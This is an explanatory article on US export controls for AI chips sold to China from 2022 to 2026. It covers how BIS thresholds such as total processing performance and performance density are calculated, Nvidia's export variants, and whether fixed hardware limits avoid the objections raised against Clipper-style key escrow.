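# Fixed performance limits on exported AI chips as export controls without a key

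## How AI chips are limited for export and how the limits are measured

A fixed performance limit on an AI chip is a maximum that the chip's maker sets during design or manufacture and that nobody should be able to change later. Such limits became part of trade policy somewhat indirectly in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to require a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, responded with versions of its chips that fall below the BIS threshold. The best known are the A800, the H800 and the H20.

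Governments have tried before to build controls into technology that other people use. The most contested case was encryption, where some schemes would have given the state a spare key to everyone's data. A slower chip has no spare key, so it looks like a much simpler control. How much simpler depends on technical details, starting with which of a chip's speeds the rules cover and how the maker reduces that speed.

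### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of processor originally made for video games. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs are useful for AI because the core of an AI workload is multiplying matrices and vectors (grids and rows of numbers), and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once.

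A neural network consists largely of such grids. In training, the chip runs examples through the network, calculates how far the output is from the target, and computes a small correction to each of the network's numbers, called parameters. It repeats this over a very large amount of data. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the parameters. A language model takes in text, performs the multiplications, and produces the next token (a word or piece of a word), then the one after that.

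A chip's computing power is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. Nvidia's data sheet (2021) for the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, gives a peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are numbers stored as sixteen binary digits. The figure follows from the chip's layout. The A100 has 108 computing units, and each can do 1,024 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers per clock tick (Nvidia, 2020). Each step counts as two operations, and the clock runs at about 1.41 billion ticks per second, which gives 312 trillion operations per second.

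Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 2,039 GB/s. A language model with 40 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill that memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip would have to read every parameter once, which would take about 39 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, would take about a quarter of a millisecond. Operators reduce the difference by serving many users with each pass through the memory, but memory bandwidth is still often the figure that matters most when a chip is running a model. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double, so the gap between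 them has been growing.

Interconnect bandwidth, also in GB/s, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters most in training. Developers of large models spread the work over thousands of chips, which is known as clustering, and the chips must exchange corrections and intermediate results throughout the run. Nvidia (2020) writes in the data sheet for its A100 servers that spreading work over several GPUs "requires extremely fast movement of data". The company's own connection for this is NVLink. An A100 has twelve NVLink links, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 600 GB/s. PCIe, the standard connector between a GPU and the rest of a computer, carries 64 GB/s on the same chip. NVLink connects chips within a server, and traffic between servers runs over a slower network.

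### The legal threshold and the physical limit

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to its list of controlled goods in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The entry describes chips by their performance. Exporters need a licence to ship chips that fit the description to China, and BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial. The rules do not require anyone to slow a chip down, but 3A090 does not apply to chips that fall short of its description. Other parts of the regulations, such as the controls on supercomputers, may still apply to those chips.

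The legal threshold is set in a written rule, and chipmakers meet it by physically limiting their own products, choosing what to disable or leave out. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, chip designers including Nvidia legally developed the early export variants to fall below the thresholds so that they could keep selling to China. BIS can change the threshold by issuing a new rule, but that does not change the speed of chips that buyers in China already own.

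Nvidia has limited its chips for export in two ways. It slowed the A800's link to other chips without reducing the chip's computing power. It later shipped the H20 with fewer working computing units, which gave it much less computing power.

Chipmakers routinely ship chips with some units switched off. The A100's die, the piece of silicon inside it, has 128 computing units in its full design, but the A100 that Nvidia sells worldwide uses 108. Makers do this partly because few dies that large are made without a fault, and switching off the faulty parts makes the rest usable. CSET also notes that makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, after the wafer is finished. For export variants, makers switch off units to comply with legal limits.

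### The October 2022 test

The original version of entry 3A090 had two conditions, and it covered a chip only if the chip met both.

The first concerned interconnect bandwidth. A chip met it if its total transfer rate was 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions and all of the chip's inputs and outputs. BIS excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", the working memory attached to the chip, so memory bandwidth did not count toward the threshold.

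The second condition set a threshold of 4,800 for a computing power score, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. BIS gave the example of a chip that reaches the threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and on the A100's specialised matrix units (Nvidia's name for them is tensor cores) halving the length doubles the rate. Applied to the figures in Nvidia's data sheet, the formula gives these scores:

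| Number format on the A100 | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point (tensor cores) | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| 32-bit floating point (standard units) | 19.5 | 32 | 624 |
| 16-bit floating point (tensor cores) | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer (tensor cores) | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 4-bit integer (tensor cores) | 1,248 | 4 | 4,992 |

If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the rule counts the highest score. The table shows why this is needed. The A100 scores 624 on standard 32-bit arithmetic, far below the threshold, but anyone training a large model on it would use the 16-bit mode. If the rule had named a single format, a designer could have cut the chip's speed in that format and left the others at full speed.

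The data sheet also lists doubled rates, including 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. These apply to "sparse" data, where at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. BIS counts only the rates for dense data, in which the chip must process every number, so the doubled rates do not affect the score.

The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the 4,800 threshold, and its NVLink connection alone runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the other threshold. It therefore met both conditions, and Nvidia could no longer ship it to China without a licence.

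The A800 has the same computing power as the A100. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide for servers containing the chip, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives the same score of 4,992. According to the guide, the two models differ only in the speed of NVLink, which is 600 GB/s on the A100 and 400 GB/s on the A800. The test counted all inputs and outputs, so the 64 GB/s of the PCIe connector arguably belongs in the total too, but that only brings the A800 to 464 GB/s. The A800 therefore did not meet the first condition, and the entry did not cover it, regardless of its score.

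These figures mostly match Nvidia's own. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 also lists the 400 GB/s link. It gives a peak of 623.8 trillion operations per second without naming the number format. This looks like the doubled rate for sparse data at 16 bits, since half of it is about 312 trillion. The Lenovo guide appears to be wrong in listing 8,192 processing cores for the A800, which is the number on a complete die. Nvidia lists 6,912, the same as on the A100, and the peak rate of 312 trillion fits that count.

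The slower link adds time whenever chips exchange data. Sending 80 gigabytes of corrections from one chip to another takes about 0.27 seconds at the A100's rate of 300 GB/s in each direction, and 0.4 seconds at the A800's 200 GB/s. Both chips do the arithmetic between exchanges at the same speed.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 under control, and redefined the score. Companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed more than one way of calculating it. The new name was total processing performance (TPP), and the formula is:

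TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations on its data sheets. The A100 performs 156 trillion of these steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, as before.

In 2022, the bit length was that of the longest input or output of an operation. In 2023, BIS narrowed this to the inputs of the multiplication, mostly to make the wording more precise. The change matters because AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. On a literal reading of the older text, the A100 could have been scored at 32 bits, giving it 9,984.

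BIS bases TPP on a chip's theoretical maximum processing rate, which it assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature. No chip sustains that rate on real work. TPP also doesn't reflect how quickly a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with neighbouring chips, so two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in usefulness. CSET explains that exporters have to calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so a manufacturer gains nothing by mounting several small chips on one board.

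Small chips on separate boards are another matter, and the 2023 rule added a second measure to deal with them:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

BIS wanted to prevent buyers from getting around the control by "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together match a restricted one. A small modern chip has a low TPP but a high density of computing power. CSET treats this density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into the same area. Older chips with a similar TPP, which BIS had less interest in controlling, have a lower density.

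The applicable die area is the total area of the logic dies (the ones that do the computing) made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it. In practice, this covers manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres and below. CSET reports that a US official clarified in a November 2023 briefing that the whole area of such a die counts, including the caches (small, fast stores of data on the die). The separate stacks of memory next to the die in the same package do not count. If they did, a maker could lower a chip's performance density just by adding memory. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

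Because the whole die counts, units that the maker has switched off still add to the area. Nvidia switched off units in this way to make the H20. Each of the A100's 108 working units contributes about 46 points of TPP. With five of them switched off and the clock speed unchanged, the chip would score about 4,761, just under the 2022 threshold, and keep its 600 GB/s link. Its density would fall proportionally, to about 5.76, since the area stays at 826 square millimetres. Removing the same five units from the design would lower the TPP equally but also shrink the die, so the density would drop by less.

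### The sense in which a fixed limit has no key

In key escrow, a third party holds a copy of the keys to encrypted data so that the state can read the data with authorisation. The US government proposed key escrow for telephone calls in 1993, using a device called the Clipper chip. Exceptional access is the broader term for any built-in way for an authorised outsider to get into an otherwise secure system. Both depend on a secret or a privileged route that somebody has to guard for as long as the system is in use, and many of the objections were about what would happen if it leaked.

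A fixed limit has no key, meaning that no one holds a secret that could lift it. If some of a chip's links or computing units are missing or permanently disabled, no password can restore the full speed. The limit also does not let outsiders such as BIS or Nvidia read what the chip is processing or shut it down. An adjustable mechanism, by contrast, is a control that someone can change, renew or revoke after sale, usually with a cryptographic key.

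Whether a chip's performance limit is fixed without a key depends on how the chip is engineered. If only firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's hardware, held a link back, and the chip accepted only firmware with the maker's digital signature, the maker would hold a key to the limit. The 2022 rule partly excluded such designs. Its interconnect condition applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" a rate of 600 GB/s, so a chip that could be reprogrammed to run at full speed would have counted as a full-speed chip. Nvidia's data sheet for the workstation A800 lists the lower link speed of 400 GB/s but not how the speed was reduced. Eight of the A100's twelve links would carry 400 GB/s, so the figure is consistent with four disabled links, but it is equally consistent with twelve slower ones.

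## The chips and the rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS has rewritten its limits on AI chips several times since 2022, and Nvidia responded to the first two versions with new chips just below the limits. The table lists the main chips and applies each performance test to all of them, including chips that did not exist when BIS wrote the test. "Licence" means that exporters need a licence to ship the chip to China. The last column refers to a January 2026 rule, under which BIS considers applications case by case for chips below ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

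| Chip | TPP | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | January 2026 ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence | Below |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence | Licence | Below |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence | Below |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence | Below |
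| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence (separate order since April 2025) | Below |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence | Licence | Below |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Licence | Licence | Above |

Each TPP figure is the chip's peak speed on dense data multiplied by the bit length of the operations. The H100, H800 and H200, for example, all reach 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). The speeds are for the versions that fit Nvidia's own server boards, and some plug-in cards are slower.

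### The A800 and the H800

The US government informed Nvidia of the first restriction by letter. In a filing to investors at the end of August 2022, Nvidia reported that it now needed a licence to export the A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China and Russia. The requirement also covered any later Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. This two-part test therefore applied to Nvidia some weeks before BIS published it for all companies.

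The public version applied only to China. Entry 3A090 took effect on 21 October 2022, two weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide by the law firm Arent Fox. BIS later said it gave short notice because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. It argued that China was seeking advanced chips to train AI models for military use, including the design of weapons of mass destruction. BIS also wanted to avoid undercutting American technology companies or interfering unduly with trade, and described its approach as "calibrated". That concern probably helps explain why the first test left room for a slightly slower product.

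Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022 and the H800, a China version of the H100, in March 2023. Both relied on a slower link to stay outside 3A090. The H800 relied on the slower link much more, because its TPP of 15,824 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, while the A800 exceeds the threshold by only 4%.

Published figures for the H800's chip-to-chip link speed differ. Reuters reported at the launch, citing a source in the Chinese chip industry, that Nvidia had cut the speed to about half that of the H100. Some outlets gave the figure as 300 GB/s, which is half the 600 GB/s maximum of the H100's plug-in card version. Half of the server-board version's 900 GB/s would be 450 GB/s. A more reliable figure comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by its engineers on their hardware, reports that Nvidia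 reduced the link speed from 900 to 400 GB/s.

DeepSeek's earlier technical report on the same model uses 160 GB/s, which is roughly the bandwidth its engineers found achievable in one direction. The 400 GB/s figure counts both directions, so the chip can send at most 200 GB/s. Eight of the H100's eighteen links, at 50 GB/s each, would also carry 400 GB/s. Adding the 128 GB/s of the H800's PCIe connector brings the total to 528 GB/s, still below the 2022 threshold.

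The same paper mentions a second reduction, in the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers, but AI training hardly does, so this made little difference to buyers who wanted the chip for language models.

Chinese demand for both chips was high. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Nvidia told investors that autumn that China and the other affected countries had been generating 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia has not published unit sales for either chip.

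### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the test on 17 October 2023, after a year of monitoring it. BIS had concluded from public comments, press reports and intelligence that some chips outside the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its explanation does not name the chips, but the A800 and H800 are the obvious candidates. If a chip with less than half the interconnect bandwidth of a controlled chip was nearly as good for training, interconnect bandwidth was a poor way to separate the two.

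The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the press release for the rule, announced that BIS was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. BIS kept the threshold of 4,800 for computing power, which was now enough to trigger the control by itself. It also added performance density, "to preempt future workarounds", and split 3A090 into two tiers:

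| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Shipping data-centre chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 | Notify BIS first |

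The second line of the table targets small, modern chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls in the upper tier if its die is smaller than about 270 square millimetres, since 1,600 ÷ 270 is just over 5.92. Three such chips would together match the 4,800 threshold. Density makes no difference for chips with a TPP below 1,600.

BIS created the lower tier for less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters could ship these to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They had to tell BIS before the first shipment, and the government then had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence. The A100 from the previous section, with five of its computing units switched off, would have fallen in this tier. Its TPP of 4,761 and density of 5.76 are both slightly too low for the upper tier.

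The rules treated consumer chips separately. Entry 3A090 no longer applied to a chip if its maker had not designed or marketed it for data centres and its TPP was below 4,800. Above 4,800, such chips qualified for the notification procedure. A gaming card and a data-centre chip with the same TPP could therefore have different legal status. Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scores about 5,285. In December 2023 the company began selling a China version, the RTX 4090 D, with fewer working cores and a score of about 4,700.

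The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS did this because it had seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It did not restrict renting chips over the internet, but it asked cloud companies and others to comment on whether it should, and returned to the question three years later.

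Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November. Nvidia reported on 24 October that the government had brought the date forward for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This immediately stopped shipments of the A800 and H800, along with the A100, H100 and the newer L40S. The A800 had been on sale in China for about a year and the H800 for about seven months. China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 20–25% to what the company called a mid-single-digit percentage in the quarter to January 2024.

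The chips that buyers had already received kept working as before. DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

### The H20 and the two reversals of 2025

Within weeks of the new rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis published specifications for three more Nvidia chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. Each sits just below a different threshold in 3A090, so none of them needed even a notification. The H20 has a density of about 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, which would put it in the lower tier if its density were 3.2 or more, but its density is 3.14. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 at which density starts to count.

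The H20 was the most important of the three. It uses the same die as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's rate. The gap is much smaller on standard 32-bit arithmetic, where the H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second and the H100 performs 67 trillion. Nvidia therefore did more than switch off whole computing units. It must have slowed the matrix units, which do most AI work, far more than the rest of the chip.

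The rest of the H20 is as fast as the H100 or faster. It has the full 900 GB/s link, which the 2023 rule no longer counted, and its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, compared with the H100's 3,350 GB/s. In the earlier example of a 40-billion-parameter model, the H20 would read all the parameters in 20 milliseconds and the H100 in about 24. The H20 is therefore slightly better than the H100, which BIS restricts, at producing text for a single user, although it is much worse at training.

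Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024. The company's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was about $17.1 billion in the financial year to January 2025. That total includes gaming cards and other products, so it is an upper bound on H20 sales.

Neither of two large rules issued at the end of the Biden administration restricted the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a third paragraph to the entry, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It restricted sales of the memory by itself, but not memory already attached to an AI processor. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere in the world. It would have capped most countries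 at a total of 790 million TPP each up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a company filing of 15 April. The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

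The wording refers to the two speeds that the October 2023 test had left out. The government restricted the H20 by an order to the company, as it had done with the A100 in 2022, and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, so anyone reading only the published performance test would still have concluded that the chip was exempt.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in that quarter before the order arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments because the chip had few potential buyers outside China.

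The government changed course in July 2025, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, accepted the same terms for its own China chip. Nvidia later told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the payment into effect.

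Few sales followed. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July, and about $50 million of H20 revenue in the quarter to October. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases, partly because they suspected that the chip contained hidden controls. The H20's commercial life in China lasted about a year and ended with a licence order that the US government reversed too late to revive sales.

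### The January 2026 rule

After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in late 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Unlike the H20, which is an export variant, the H200 is a chip Nvidia sells at full speed around the world. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The ceilings appear to be based on the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The rule sets no ceiling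 on interconnect bandwidth, but applicants have to report it.

To qualify for this review, the exporter has to accept a number of conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay any order from an American customer or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for the American market.
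- The buyer must screen its own customers, prevent unauthorised remote use, and have adequate physical security.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale must test the chips there before export.

The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. It checks the TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and interconnect bandwidth against the application. Under the earlier rules, BIS had largely accepted the maker's published figures.

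A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit under the first condition, half of American sales, is zero. BIS also restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. Under this wording, a company gains nothing by designing a slower chip for China and does better to offer one that Americans already buy.

BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to prevent shortages for American customers. In 2023, BIS had argued that China should not get chips able to train advanced models with military uses. The H200 can train such models. The later rule allows sales of chips well above the performance level that the earlier rule treated as too dangerous to sell, as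 long as the United States keeps a lead in volume.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. The US government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese companies that want the same chips for a data centre in another country still face a presumption of denial.

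### What Nvidia delivered in 2026

More than seven months passed before Nvidia reported sales. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) described the first deliveries in late August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in the preceding weeks, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix. The United States had approved up to 100,000 per company. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put H200 sales to China at less than 1% of data-centre revenue for the quarter to July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the sales were less than $890 million.

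Sales peaked in the following quarter. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October, only about 2% of its data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the period. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had not included any in its forecast.

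Her statement that shipments had stopped is much clearer evidence than the forecast, although she did not say whether they might resume. The forecast alone would have been weak evidence, because Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast and then made $2.4 billion there.

Chinese policy seems to have limited deliveries more than American policy did. The US government had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval of large-scale imports.

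The estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In December 2025, Reuters reported a price of about $27,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales by late October, or the estimate is too high. The evidence for chips in use in mainland China supports a figure in the tens of thousands. That is a small fraction of the million or so chips the United States was prepared to let the ten companies buy, if each had permission to buy 100,000.

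### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the legal position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia or Norway could therefore rent a Chinese customer time on chips that would have needed a licence to be shipped to China.

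By 2026 the rentals were large. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, reported that Tencent was renting the 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia for five years. Neither company has disclosed which chips they are. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, described a smaller arrangement in Norway, where ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary was a customer of the British cloud company Nscale. The B200 is a generation newer than the H200 and well above the January 2026 ceilings, so even an approved buyer could not have expected a licence to bring it into China.

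The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's aim as stopping companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips covered by 3A090, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

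The conversion into chips is a division. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 is about 758.3. A data centre can therefore provide 758 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the threshold, and the 759th takes it over. Nvidia's standard servers hold eight chips each, so this happens with the 95th server. The number depends on the chip:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP |
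|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

The H100 and H200 count equally because TPP doesn't measure memory, although the H200 reads its memory 43% faster. The H20 is below every threshold in 3A090, so the new control doesn't appear to cover it.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. The 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72 million, six times the threshold. Tencent's 100,000 chips would exceed it many times over even if they were all A100s.

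A cloud company cannot avoid the control just by spreading a customer over several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance work between them as one system. The control also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements open to challenge. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

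The same rule adds a licence requirement for shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. It also formally removes most of the January 2025 diffusion rule, which the government had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to verify where their chips are, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of late November. Nvidia has not given a start date. CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which would be enough to detect that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China. They would not reveal whether a customer in China was remotely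 using a chip in Malaysia, which is the problem the November rule addresses.

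## The view that a limit with no key avoids the objections to key escrow

Critics of built-in controls on AI chips often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which the US government wanted to hold spare keys. Defenders of a fixed performance limit can reply that Clipper's critics objected to the keys, and that a chip with a fixed limit has no key. This is largely correct, but critics of key escrow raised at least seven objections, and some had little to do with keys.

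### Clipper and its critics

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, developed Clipper's encryption algorithm, according to the National Law Review. Officials wanted the spare keys because they feared losing wiretaps. In 1992, a year before the government proposed Clipper, an FBI unit predicted that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps.

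In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze revealed a major flaw in the Clipper chip's escrow design. A user could forge the data that the device sent to help investigators find its key, which disabled the escrow but left the encryption working. According to a press report on MacSurfer, the flaw ensured Clipper's failure.

The government also backed schemes in which private companies would hold the keys, and it used export rules to encourage them. Companies that committed to building "key recovery" into their products could export encryption on more favourable terms. The Commerce Department wrote those rules, and it now limits AI chip exports through BIS.

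In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and computer scientists examined the proposals and identified two features that all the schemes shared. Each gave a third party a covert way to read encrypted data, separate from the normal process of decryption, and each depended on a highly sensitive secret key that somebody had to protect for a long time. The group argued that the problems came from the government's requirements, so better engineering would not remove them. Investigators wanted access to almost all encrypted calls and files within two hours, at any time of day, and without the user's knowledge.

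The US government gave up on escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and the European Union. After the FBI's director and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted phones and messages, all eleven authors returned to the subject with four new colleagues. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) concluded that exceptional access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because much more now depended on encryption.

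A fixed limit has neither of the features in the 1997 definition, so the objections that follow directly from those features do not apply to it. The other objections need to be checked one at a time.

### Stolen keys and new ways in

An escrow agent holds the keys to other people's data, which makes the agent worth attacking. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), a revised edition of the first report, warned that a thief with a single private key might be able to read most of a company's data. Several commercial products were weaker still, because they protected every user's keys with one key belonging to the recovery agent. Security engineers would normally keep such a key offline or split it between several people, but investigators' demand for rapid access made both impractical. By 2015 the group could also cite thefts from institutions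 that should have been good at guarding secrets. Attackers had taken the master data behind the login tokens of RSA, a security company, and the personnel records of US government employees.

A fixed limit gives a thief nothing comparable to steal. If Nvidia permanently disabled parts of the H20, someone with the chip's complete design files would learn which parts those were but would not gain the means to turn them back on. Nvidia has made a similar claim about an earlier chip, the A800. In AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, a spokesperson said that the A800's hardware keeps it within the government's limit and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

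Limited chips do contain keys for other purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of possible controls on AI hardware, describes keys fused into the H100 at manufacture that help ensure the chip starts only with signed firmware. The H20 uses the same die, so it probably has them too. Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key could do serious harm, but the performance limit doesn't add to that risk, because they could do the same harm to a full-speed H100.

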